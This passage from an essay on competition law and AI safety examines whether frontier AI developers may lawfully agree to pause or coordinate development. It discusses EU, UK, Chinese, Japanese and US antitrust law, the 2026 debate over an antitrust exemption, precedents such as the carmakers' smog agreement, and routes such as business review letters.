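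A concerted practice is looser than an agreement and covers competitors who, in the Court's words, "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". If a company learns a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market, European courts presume it took them into account. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile operators, the Court held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice. A private call in which Alder tells Birch that it has stopped training would therefore risk breaking competition law in Europe, even if Birch promised nothing.

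Public statements are safer. Hua and Belfield warn that matching public promises could amount to a common understanding, citing an investigation of container shipping lines that had announced future price increases. But the Commission reached only a preliminary view before closing the case in 2016, when the lines promised to change their announcements. The wood pulp producers won most of their case in 1993, when the Court held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them, and that announcing prices to customers was not in itself an infringement. The chief executives' posts of 12 September would probably not be enough on their own in Europe either.

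### The European verdict on different kinds of cooperation

Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies. They assume that both competition law and AI safety are worth protecting, and look for a lawful version of each form. The main ones are:

| Form of cooperation | Their view of the legal risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Promising to assist a rival that is close to building general AI | Serious, especially between close competitors | Each company decides alone |
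| Promising to give away extreme profits | Low | Promise an independent trust, not rivals |
| Developing secure hardware with chip makers | Low, since the partners rarely compete | Treat any later deal among AI companies as a standard |
| Inspecting a rival's development work | Considerable | Use an independent inspector |
| Comparing how much computing power each company uses | High, because computing is a major cost | Report to a third party |
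| Warning rivals before a release so that they can object | High | Let an independent body review the plan |
| Lending engineers to a rival | Hard to control | Send an outside body's staff instead |
| Paying people who find safety faults | Low | Disclose only what explains the fault |
| Common tests and records of how a system works | Low if voluntary and open | Publish the procedure |
| Common rules on publishing research | Low if they are advice, higher if they require secrecy | Keep them voluntary |

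They wrote before the Commission replaced its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023, so some details are out of date, but Article 101 itself has not changed.

Their longest analysis concerns the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a leading rival and assist it. As a statement on OpenAI's own website, the promise is outside Article 101. But if OpenAI persuaded its rivals to make the same promise, the companies could break the law as soon as they reached that understanding, even if nobody ever came close to building general AI.

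Keeping the promise could be a second violation. OpenAI could lawfully move its researchers to safety work on its own initiative, as long as it did not arrange the timing or method with the leader. If it joined the leader's project, the two would have a joint research agreement. The EU approves such agreements in advance, as a category, through a regulation called a block exemption. But competitors lose its protection if they limit output, or if together they hold more than 25% of the existing market, as the leader and OpenAI well might. The market-share limit doesn't apply to a product that creates completely new demand, but in that case enough rivals must still be trying to build it.

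Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating early, leaving some competitors out, and moving the weaker company's staff to safety research instead of dismissing them. They admit that this partly contradicts the purpose of the promise. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's charter suggests it would stop competing when a rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By then OpenAI might be close to success itself, and European law is strictest when each partner could have finished the product alone.

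An agreement, including a joint pause, has better legal prospects when more developers stay outside it, but it then slows the race less. Hua and Belfield would accept a partial agreement that slows the race without ending it, but this may not reassure a developer whose strongest competitor has refused to join.

Hua and Belfield think that telling rivals about a release in advance could be a restriction by object if it gives companies an occasion to agree on a delay. They prefer an independent body that judges each release against criteria published in advance. Their warning is also relevant to the notice of a failed test in Alaga and Schuett's "Coordinated Pausing".

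### The exception in Article 101(3)

The third paragraph of Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that the benefit does not require.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

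The companies have to prove all four. Until 2004 they could ask the Commission for an individual exemption. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin 2026) points out that the EU has abolished this procedure and concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, and in 2020 it sent makers of generic medicines a letter approving their cooperation against shortages. It can also declare in the public interest that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, though it has never done so. Without such help, developers must judge for themselves whether their agreement is legal, and they are liable if they are wrong.

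Three decisions about the environment show how the conditions might work for AI.

**Washing machines.** Manufacturers and importers with more than 90% of the European market agreed to stop selling the least energy-efficient washing machines. They submitted the agreement through their trade association, CECED, under the old procedure. In 1999 the Commission found that the agreement restricted competition, because it reduced choice and could raise prices, but still exempted it. Buyers would recover the extra cost of a better machine through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. The Commission also estimated that society's gain from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra cost, and thought this would have been enough even if buyers had saved nothing. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and other features, so the agreement met the fourth condition despite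 their market share.

This is the most helpful precedent for AI developers. The Commission let nearly a whole industry keep a harmful product off the market, and it counted benefits to people other than the buyers. But the manufacturers withdrew their worst machines while better ones stayed on sale, whereas a joint pause would withhold the best models. An agreement to stop selling models that fail a well-defined safety test, while safer models remain on sale, would be a closer parallel. The benefits of the washing machine agreement were also easy to measure, because engineers know how much electricity a machine uses and how much pollution a power station produces.

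**Dutch coal plants.** In 2013 the Dutch government and more than forty organisations signed a national energy agreement. Under it, electricity companies would close five coal plants from the 1980s, which had about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets gave an informal opinion against the joint closure. It estimated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers about €75 million a year, while cleaner air would be worth only about €30 million. It gave no credit for lower carbon emissions, because the EU caps total emissions and other companies could have used the closed plants' permits.

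The missing carbon benefit is the part of the opinion most relevant to AI. If three developers pause and rent their idle chips to a fourth that continues, they may have moved the danger without reducing it. They would have to show that other developers could not or would not soon do the same work. The opinion also suggests that political support does not excuse a private agreement. The Dutch government still got the old plants closed by setting efficiency requirements they could not meet.

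In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had limited competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a liquid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank would have allowed more cleaning between refills. The companies could clean better than the law required, but they agreed on tank sizes and on how much liquid the cars would use, which assured each that the others would not try to do better. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, about a billion dollars, according to Clubic, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated a restriction on technical development alone as a cartel.

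AI developers could argue that their case is different because the carmakers held back a safeguard, whereas a pause holds back a dangerous capability. But the decision shows that the Commission will punish companies for agreeing to limit technology even if they don't fix prices. A common safety standard should therefore be a minimum that every developer may exceed. The Commission told the carmakers that some of their other cooperation was acceptable, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. Developers could similarly share a testing method, as long as each remained free to test more thoroughly.

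Cooperation for a good cause can also turn into collusion on prices. Hua and Belfield cite Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel, which worked together to reduce laundry detergent packaging and the amount of powder per wash. The companies used the project to keep prices stable, and in 2011 Procter & Gamble and Unilever paid a total of €315 million in fines.

### Does an avoided catastrophe benefit consumers?

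The US Supreme Court has refused to weigh safety against competition. European law is more open to safety arguments, but the benefit to the product's consumers still matters. In 1994 the European Commission approved a joint venture for a new type of car glass partly because it would make driving safer. That benefit went to the people who bought the glass, whereas a pause in AI development would also protect people who don't use the developers' products.

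The Commission addressed a similar problem in the sustainability chapter of its 2023 guidelines, where it recognised three kinds of benefit. A product can be better for its buyer. Buyers can also value its effect on others, as when they pay more for coffee grown under fair conditions. Finally, a whole population can benefit, whether or not anyone would pay for the benefit. These collective benefits count only to the extent that they reach consumers in the market concerned. Cleaner air from cleaner fuel can count because the drivers who buy the fuel also breathe the air. But if farmers grow cotton with fewer pesticides, the benefit goes to people near the fields, who are mostly not the people buying the shirts.

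By this reasoning, preventing an AI catastrophe can count, because subscribers would be among the victims. If a pause prevented €10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the EU's 450 million inhabitants, and 90 million of them used frontier models, those users' share would be €2 billion. The pause could satisfy the second condition if it cost them less than that. The other €8 billion would not count. But Hua and Belfield note that "consumers" includes businesses and users further along the supply chain. As hospitals, banks and power companies adopt AI, more people become indirect customers, and nearly the whole benefit could count.

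Developers would also have to show that AI safety belongs in the sustainability chapter. Its definition of sustainability is broad and includes human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as the climate. Protecting a power grid from AI-assisted attacks fits quite well. However, the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of Article 101, and the treaty's four conditions apply whatever an agreement is called.

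The chapter includes a soft safe harbor for common standards, which requires, among other things, that participation is open and voluntary and that companies may exceed the standard. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants hold no more than 20% of the market. Constantin calls this the only soft safe harbor the EU has written for competitors' standards, but ordinary technical standards can also escape the prohibition if they are open, transparent and voluntary. Neither route would cover a joint pause, because a pause goes well beyond setting a standard.

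The guidelines are more favorable to developers on the third condition. They allow that companies may need an agreement if the first to adopt a costly improvement would lose business to the others, which is the developers' central complaint. The fourth condition allows a temporary loss of competition if it has no lasting effect on the market. A short pause might meet that condition if developers continued to compete with their existing models, but an indefinite pause probably would not.

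The hardest part for developers would be providing the evidence. Hua and Belfield describe a case about card fees in which the Commission rejected MasterCard's appeal to general economic theory and demanded detailed facts. European courts ask whether a benefit is more likely than not, and a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening doesn't meet that standard. The developers' best answer is that lowering the risk is itself the benefit, just as a smoke alarm is valuable even though most houses never burn down. They would then need to prove that a pause probably reduces the danger, but not that disaster is probable.

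Hua and Belfield add that European enforcers, like American courts, usually assume that competition makes products safer. Developers would have to show that competition makes AI less safe.

An agreement might also be lawful without meeting the conditions of Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. But in *European Superleague* (2023), the Court said this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object. The *Wouters* reasoning might help a body that sets professional rules for AI safety, but probably not companies that agree to stop their output.

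### What Brussels said in September 2026

The Commission's early comments were cautious. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that on 17 September Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. The headline's claim that competition mitigates risk is close to the opposite of what the developers would have to prove.

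Asked about slowing AI, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to the EU's AI Act. According to Ekonomist's Turkish news report *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, he said the Commission was enforcing the Act and had sent its first requests for information. He added that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the most advanced models and was testing them. He did not know of any contact from Anthropic about its proposal, and the report includes no comment from him on competition law.

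The AI Act could count against the developers, because an agreement is hard to call indispensable if a law already achieves its aim. But Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act's duties to test models, reduce risks and report incidents generally don't apply to internal research models before they come to market. Developers could say that their agreement covers a danger that the Act leaves out, as the Hugging Face attack showed, although the Commission could answer that the EU should amend the Act. Huijts thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't keep new companies out of the market or stop them from growing.

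### Britain

British law has almost the same prohibition, in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, and similar conditions for an exception. Since Brexit, British courts no longer have to follow new European judgments, so the two systems may slowly diverge. Chapter I now also applies to agreements carried out entirely abroad if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect in the United Kingdom.

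The Competition and Markets Authority, the British enforcer, published guidance on green agreements in October 2023. For most environmental agreements, the authority counts benefits to the consumers who buy the products concerned, but for agreements that fight climate change it counts benefits to all British consumers, because it regards climate change as an exceptional threat to everybody. Developers could make the same argument about an AI catastrophe, but the guidance doesn't cover it. The authority also offers informal advice on green agreements, and says it won't fine companies that raise an agreement with it and deal with its concerns. It could offer AI developers something similar without a new statute, but that would not stop customers from suing. Hua and Belfield cite a £14 billion claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million people, which later settled for £200 million.

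Under the Competition Act 1998, a British minister can exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies. A similar order for AI safety would come closer to Amodei's waiver than anything the European Commission can offer, although it would exempt the agreement only from British law.

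### China and Japan

China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies to foreign agreements that restrict competition in the Chinese market. It forbids competitors to agree to limit the development of new technology or products, and a joint pause appears to fit that description. The law has an exception for public interests such as saving energy, protecting the environment and disaster relief. To use it, the companies must prove that consumers share the benefit and that the agreement does not severely restrict competition. Preventing an AI disaster might qualify, though the law mentions disaster relief rather than prevention. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a pause between them would affect the Chinese market much less than one that included Chinese developers.

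Japan's Antimonopoly Act forbids a cartel only if it is "contrary to the public interest". In a 1984 case about oil companies, Japan's Supreme Court held that restricting free competition is normally contrary to the public interest, but it allowed rare exceptions for agreements that serve the Act's wider purposes. A Tokyo court considered safety as a justification in 1997. An association of toy gun makers had limited the power of its members' guns and urged shops not to stock a non-member's more powerful gun. The court accepted that protecting people from injury could justify such a restriction, but the association lost because its own members were selling guns that exceeded the limit.

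## Who supports and who opposes an antitrust exemption?

Amodei asked Washington for a "narrow waiver" covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", and people have interpreted that request differently. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, takes it to mean permission for rival developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October the companies seemed to want more than conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But several critics have responded as if the developers mainly wanted to compare safety tests, which is mostly legal already.

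An exemption has to come from Congress, and it would stop customers as well as the agencies from suing over the conduct it covers.

### A smaller exemption with some support

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) and Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) promoted a much more limited measure, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their defences in good faith, while price fixing and monopolisation would remain illegal. Banks said that America couldn't afford to lose the AI race and that its companies had to be able to defend themselves against China. He wants developers to cooperate so that they stay ahead, so his support for the bill is not evidence that he would let them agree to slow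 down.

Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, Gold reported on 17 September 2026 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The exemption apparently did not survive later negotiations.

The Senate is willing to support some antitrust exemptions. In late September it voted 77 to 22 for one that would cover the NCAA and its conferences, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). The colleges had turned to Congress after losing twice in the Supreme Court. Justice Stevens had told engineers to do the same in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). AI developers are now asking Congress for an exemption too, but they have far less support.

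### Opposition from both parties

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on X on 13 September, the day after the essay. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier, and accused them of pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He argued that they already had selfish reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product-liability claims and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

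Sacks added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He had just called the two companies a duopoly, and antitrust lawyers will also call it a cartel if a duopoly agrees to withhold a product. He may have meant only that each company should decide separately not to build it.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote on X on 14 September that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* on 19 September that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", as Mondaq quotes him.

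Andrew Ferguson, the current chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at Georgetown University in Washington on 15 September that his alarm bells went off when companies asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Mondaq also quotes his shorter version: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

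On the same day, two Republican senators raised the subject at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the director of the FBI. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said of executives who think they are about to destroy the world, "how about, stop", according to a Politico item reposted by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Josh Hawley of Missouri said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for three or four of the most powerful companies in history. He repeated this at a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 30 September, where he also opposed letting the companies write their own regulations.

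Stanley Woodward, the third-ranking official in the Justice Department and the interim head of its Antitrust Division, was friendlier. At an event in New York on 17 September, he suggested that existing law had room for cooperation on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Nobody had asked for one yet, according to Perfil's Spanish-language report *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig's account of companies approaching regulators came almost three weeks later, so the companies may have taken up the offer by then.

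Opponents of an exemption raise three objections, often more than one at a time. Some think it is unnecessary because genuine safety work is already lawful, some think it would harm competition by protecting the largest firms, and some think it is premature because official guidance would be enough. The first two are hard to reconcile, because an exemption that covered only lawful work could hardly protect anyone from competition. Someone who holds both views must suspect that the exemption would cover more than genuine safety work.

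### Is an exemption unnecessary?

Kanter is right about most technical cooperation. Three developers were already holding regular safety talks before Amodei made his request, and OpenAI's own lobbyist saw no need for a waiver. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao dismiss the request as "a ruse", but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) proposes a way to structure safety talks without a waiver, as a stopgap until Washington has better leaders.

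People who want an exemption reply that "safety work" does not clearly include limits on pace. Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, ask Woodward whether Alder may send Birch a set of prompts that defeats its safeguards. He can say yes, based on his department's 2014 statement on cybersecurity. But neither he nor Ferguson, Khan or Kanter is reported to have said that the two developers may promise each other not to start a training run above a certain size before March. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutes would protect such a promise only in part.

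Developers mostly don't need an exemption to share tests, but they probably do need one to agree on a joint limit on training. Opponents can accept this and still reject an exemption, because they would say such a limit is unlawful for a good reason. The disagreement is then about whether a joint limit would be a good thing, rather than whether it needs an exemption.

Sacks and Cruz avoid this problem by saying that the companies need no agreement, because the law already allows each to stop by itself. Sacks has a point when he says that the two leaders are well ahead of everybody else, since a company with a comfortable lead can accept a delay. However, each leader still has to worry about the other. If Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of the next developer, it can give up three months alone, but it needs some assurance from OpenAI before it gives up nine.

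Hawley offers legal liability as a different substitute for an agreement. His proposed law would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He predicts that companies would then take more care in training their models.

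Liability would also help developers defend against antitrust claims, because a company that fears a large damages award has its own reason to slow down, and under *Twombly* an independent reason makes it harder for a plaintiff to infer a conspiracy. But liability only deters harm that the company could pay for. If a company is worth $500 billion and an accident would cost $5 trillion, the company stands to lose at most a tenth of the damage. Liability therefore works worst for the largest accidents, which are the ones that worry Amodei most. The existing laws Khan points to have the same limit, and they mostly apply after somebody has been hurt.

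Even if safety work is already lawful and AI firms would win in court, they could still be sued over it. Mondaq notes that aggressive private plaintiffs may sue AI firms over their safety measures even if the agencies approve those measures. The subscribers filed their case the day after Woodward's speech in New York.

### Would it protect the largest firms?

Ferguson objects to combining an agreement among the leading developers to slow down with regulation that makes it expensive to enter the market. If the leaders slow down together and nothing holds back other companies, newcomers catch up, and the leaders have only hurt themselves. If entry is expensive but the leaders must still compete with each other, customers keep getting better models. The leaders can relax only if they have both the agreement and the regulation, because then they don't have to fear each other or anyone new. On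 this view, Amodei's plan is suspicious because it asks for an agreement among the leaders and for rules that would bind companies outside it.

The cost of the rules matters because much of it doesn't depend on a company's size. Anthropic, for example, pays its evaluator, Accenture, $200 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 40% for one with $500 million. A smaller developer might need a much cheaper evaluation, but only if the rules allow it.

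Smaller developers such as Cohere object to the plan. Cohere's Aidan Gomez, writing the day after Amodei's essay, called the plan the "latest in a string" of attempts by Silicon Valley's incumbents to shape AI regulation, according to The Indian Express. He agreed with Amodei that AI is important, but argued that this is the reason not to let a few companies write its rules. Cohere is a competitor with an interest in the outcome, as are others who know the industry well. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers and regulators have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

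The American Conservative makes the argument in more detail and adds a financial motive. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, so the savings from a joint slowdown would be welcome. The magazine compares the developers to the bootleggers and Baptists in an old economists' story. Both groups supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because it was good for business.

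It also gives two historical parallels. American railway cartels lobbied for a law that made them publish their rates, so that no railway could secretly undercut the others. The magazine sees the same purpose in Amodei's wish to verify every developer's commitments. The second is the National Recovery Administration of 1933, which let industries write their own codes of "fair competition", exempt from antitrust law. Many of the codes set minimum prices or limited output. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in 1935. When oil companies later argued that federal officials had encouraged them to keep surplus petrol off the market, the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that such encouragement gave them no immunity.

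The railway comparison is weaker than the magazine suggests, because every agreement, including an arms control treaty, needs some way to catch cheats. The presence of inspectors is therefore little evidence of whether an agreement is a good one. The National Recovery Administration is a better warning, because it let companies write the terms of their own exemption during an emergency.

Harm to smaller firms could also reduce safety if it limits access to open models. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, analysed it with GLM, an open Chinese model, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked that work. If the leading developers' agreement or the accompanying rules had kept such models off the market, Hugging Face would have had fewer tools.

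Supporters of an exemption can answer most of Ferguson's objection by narrowing what it covers. Congress could exempt an agreement to limit the largest training runs, but not any agreement about outsiders, such as a refusal to supply them. A small company would then be free to continue, and would probably gain ground while the leaders waited. But this makes the pause less attractive to the leaders, who will be tempted to ask for rules that cover everybody, and Ferguson's objection would apply to those rules.

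### The carmakers' smog agreement

The most useful test of the worry about cartels is *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, a 1969 suit over pollution controls. By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. The carmakers responded with a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging each other. They said publicly that this would solve the problem faster, since no company would keep a useful invention to itself.

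The Justice Department sued the trade association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors on 10 January 1969. It alleged that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing on pollution, and that no company was to install a new device before an agreed date or advertise that its cars were cleaner. The department said the companies could have fitted a device that recycles engine fumes to their 1962 models nationwide, but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, when they could have done so a year earlier.

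Independent companies disrupted that last plan. In 1964 California approved four exhaust devices they had made, and under state law that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that their own devices would be ready for 1966 after all.

The case ended without a trial in October 1969, when a federal judge approved a consent decree. The carmakers admitted nothing, but they promised not to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls. They also had to end the patent arrangement and license the patents it covered to anyone for free. The decree also restricted joint statements to regulators about what was technically possible.

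Roger Alford's warning about fixing quality fits this case, because the carmakers allegedly agreed not to make their cars cleaner. AI developers might do something similar with a monitoring system that catches dangerous behaviour but makes a model slower to respond. Each developer would like to keep its model fast, and they might agree that none will install the system until all are ready. They could describe this as careful coordination on safety, but it would make the public less safe.

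The smog case is weak evidence that a joint pause would make the public less safe, because a pause would hold back a capability instead of a safeguard. It is much better evidence about who can check companies' claims. California relied on the carmakers to say when exhaust controls would be ready, until independent firms showed that the carmakers were wrong. If the leading AI developers jointly tell Congress that they need another year to make a model safe, few outsiders will be able to contradict them. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help, if the companies can't dismiss them for unwelcome findings.

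Both supporters and opponents of an exemption can cite the case. Opponents distrust an exemption for "safety conversations" because the carmakers would have had a strong defence in 1969 if Congress had exempted "cooperation on air pollution" in 1955. But even without an exemption, the alleged conspiracy lasted for about fifteen years before the government sued. A supporter could argue that an exemption with regular supervision would have exposed the carmakers' delay earlier.

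The government's role was important because the people who breathed the smog had little chance of winning an antitrust case. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims by farmers who blamed the carmakers for crop damage, because the farmers were outside the market that the alleged conspiracy had restrained. In 2026 a court in Michigan dismissed a similar case, in which the state accused oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. The court found most of the alleged harms too indirect and found too little legal support for the theory that reduced innovation had harmed the state, according to Skadden. The AI subscribers are better placed than the farmers because they buy directly from the companies they are suing, but their complaint about slower improvement partly resembles the innovation theory that failed in Michigan. If an exemption also barred the government from suing,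 almost nobody could bring an antitrust case on behalf of bystanders harmed by an agreement like the carmakers'.

### Would guidance be enough?

The third objection, based on Woodward's offer, is that a developer wanting legal certainty can ask the Justice Department for an opinion on its plan before asking Congress to change the law. A favourable opinion would make a statute unnecessary, and after an unfavourable one Congress would at least know which part of the plan is the problem. This is a sensible order, and the developers had not tried it when Amodei asked for his waiver.

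The developers have some excuse, because Ferguson made a similar complaint when he said that the withdrawal of the agencies' collaboration guidelines in 2024 had left "millions of businesses in the dark". The two agencies took public comments on a replacement from February to May 2026, but had issued nothing when *The “Safety” Cartel*, a Substack commentary hostile to the developers' cooperation, was written.

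The guidance that Woodward mentioned might not cover agreements to limit training. According to Perfil, he said the administration was considering an update of the 2014 statement on cybersecurity. An update could explain how developers can warn each other about escaped agents or AI-assisted attacks, but the department would have to go well beyond the old statement to cover a limit on training.

Guidance also may not outlast the officials who issue it. Gail Slater left as head of the Antitrust Division after less than a year. Her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, said in April 2026 that he was open to "nuanced new approaches to a new problem", Semafor reported, but he left at the end of June. Woodward has been in charge since then. As of late November, the Senate had not voted on the nomination of Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission.

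The Federal Trade Commission has been more stable but has few commissioners. In mid-November, Ferguson was still its chair and one of only two commissioners out of a possible five, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026). The law firm Steptoe mentions rumours that he might leave, which have been denied.

The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. Steptoe's *What Does The Blue Wave Mean For Antitrust Enforcement?* (2026) expects more hearings and investigations but little immediate change in which cases the agencies bring. The new majority could pass an exemption, but the developers have no obvious reason to expect one. Khan and Kanter, the best-known Democratic antitrust enforcers of recent years, both oppose it.

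### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

Most of the officials were answering reporters or making a political point. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, asked a group of antitrust experts a more precise question. If competing AI firms agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, should the law treat that as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection?

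The Chamber, a business lobby, offered two answers. One was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can tell genuine and narrow safety cooperation from a naked restraint. The other was that an exemption or guidance is needed, because an agreement to slow innovation is risky whatever its motive. The seven answers that the Chamber quotes divide roughly like this:

| Position | Answers quoted | Main reasons |
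|---|---|---|
| No exemption, since existing law is enough | 2 | Antitrust law has long disfavoured exemptions, and a standards body could work within it |
| No exemption, but guidance would be useful | 3 | Quick replies from the agencies would reassure companies and set limits |
| Guidance, because existing law should not weigh safety against competition | 1 | Guidance is easier than a statute to correct or withdraw |
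| An exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination | 1 | Exceptions could otherwise spread |

The Chamber concludes that virtually nobody in the group wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though the experts' reasons differed. One of the two who would leave antitrust law alone wants the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers have shown that they won't protect the public on their own. The other concedes that without an exemption, fear of lawsuits may discourage some useful cooperation. An expert in the middle group recalls that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the carmakers were accused of doing. Another would like a business review letter but would also like to have more confidence in today's agencies.

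These answers don't measure opinion across the profession, because the Chamber chose the contributors and the quotations. It reports the overall balance in words such as "most" instead of numbers. It says the experts come from across the political spectrum, but they are anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether any of them advises an AI developer or one of its competitors. An offhand sentence also counts as much as a careful argument. The second option is flawed too, because it combines an exemption with guidance, and most of the contributors want only one of them.

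The expert who rejected the Chamber's first option gives the most careful answer. This person argues that a court that allows an agreement "to the extent safety requires" is trading a loss of competition for a benefit of another kind, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The contributors who trust the rule of reason to separate good cooperation from bad don't answer that point in the passages quoted, although the Chamber had asked them specifically about slowing down.

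## What legal routes to coordination exist or have been proposed?

Developers can seek several kinds of legal protection for cooperation, which differ mainly in who can still sue. A favourable letter from the Justice Department restrains only that department, while a statute can also stop customers and state governments from suing. If a law orders every developer to slow down, they are complying with that law and have no agreement to defend.

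### Asking an agency first

Developers can request a business review letter from the Justice Department without any new law. They describe a plan, and the department answers that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that the risk of the last answer has kept AI developers from asking. Developers that got this answer would have shown the government their plan and gained nothing. The department also normally publishes requests along with its answers, so customers' lawyers could read the plan too.

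The department reviews only conduct that hasn't started. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could ask about the rules of the standards authority they are planning, but not about meetings they have already held. Since the early 1990s, the department has aimed to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving the facts it needs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it promised answers within a week.

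The department can withdraw a clearance, although its regulations state that it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. A clearance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that courts may still find the agencies' guidance persuasive.

The Federal Trade Commission offers advisory opinions on similar terms. The commissioners answer questions that are new or especially important, and their staff may answer others. If the commissioners later change their minds, they won't pursue a company for what it did in good faith while relying on their opinion, but they make no such promise about staff opinions.

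Either agency could easily clear an exchange of safety tests. The 90-day pause between the invented developers Alder, Birch and Cedar would be harder to clear, because the agency would have to tolerate an apparent output restriction. Even if it agreed, the developers' subscribers could still claim treble damages.

### Registering a research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act affects private plaintiffs. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when companies complained that the threat of antitrust suits was discouraging joint research. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, even if it would otherwise be illegal per se.

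The partners can also limit their damages by telling both agencies, within 90 days of signing their agreement, who they are and what they plan to do. The agencies then publish a short notice. A plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. If three developers had caused a loss of $150 million, they would owe about that much instead of $450 million. The partners don't need anyone's approval, and the limit also applies to suits under similar state laws.

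Felstead thinks many kinds of safety research would qualify, because the Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Alder and Birch could jointly develop ways of attacking their models to find faults. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell, and he concludes it may not cover a joint pause.

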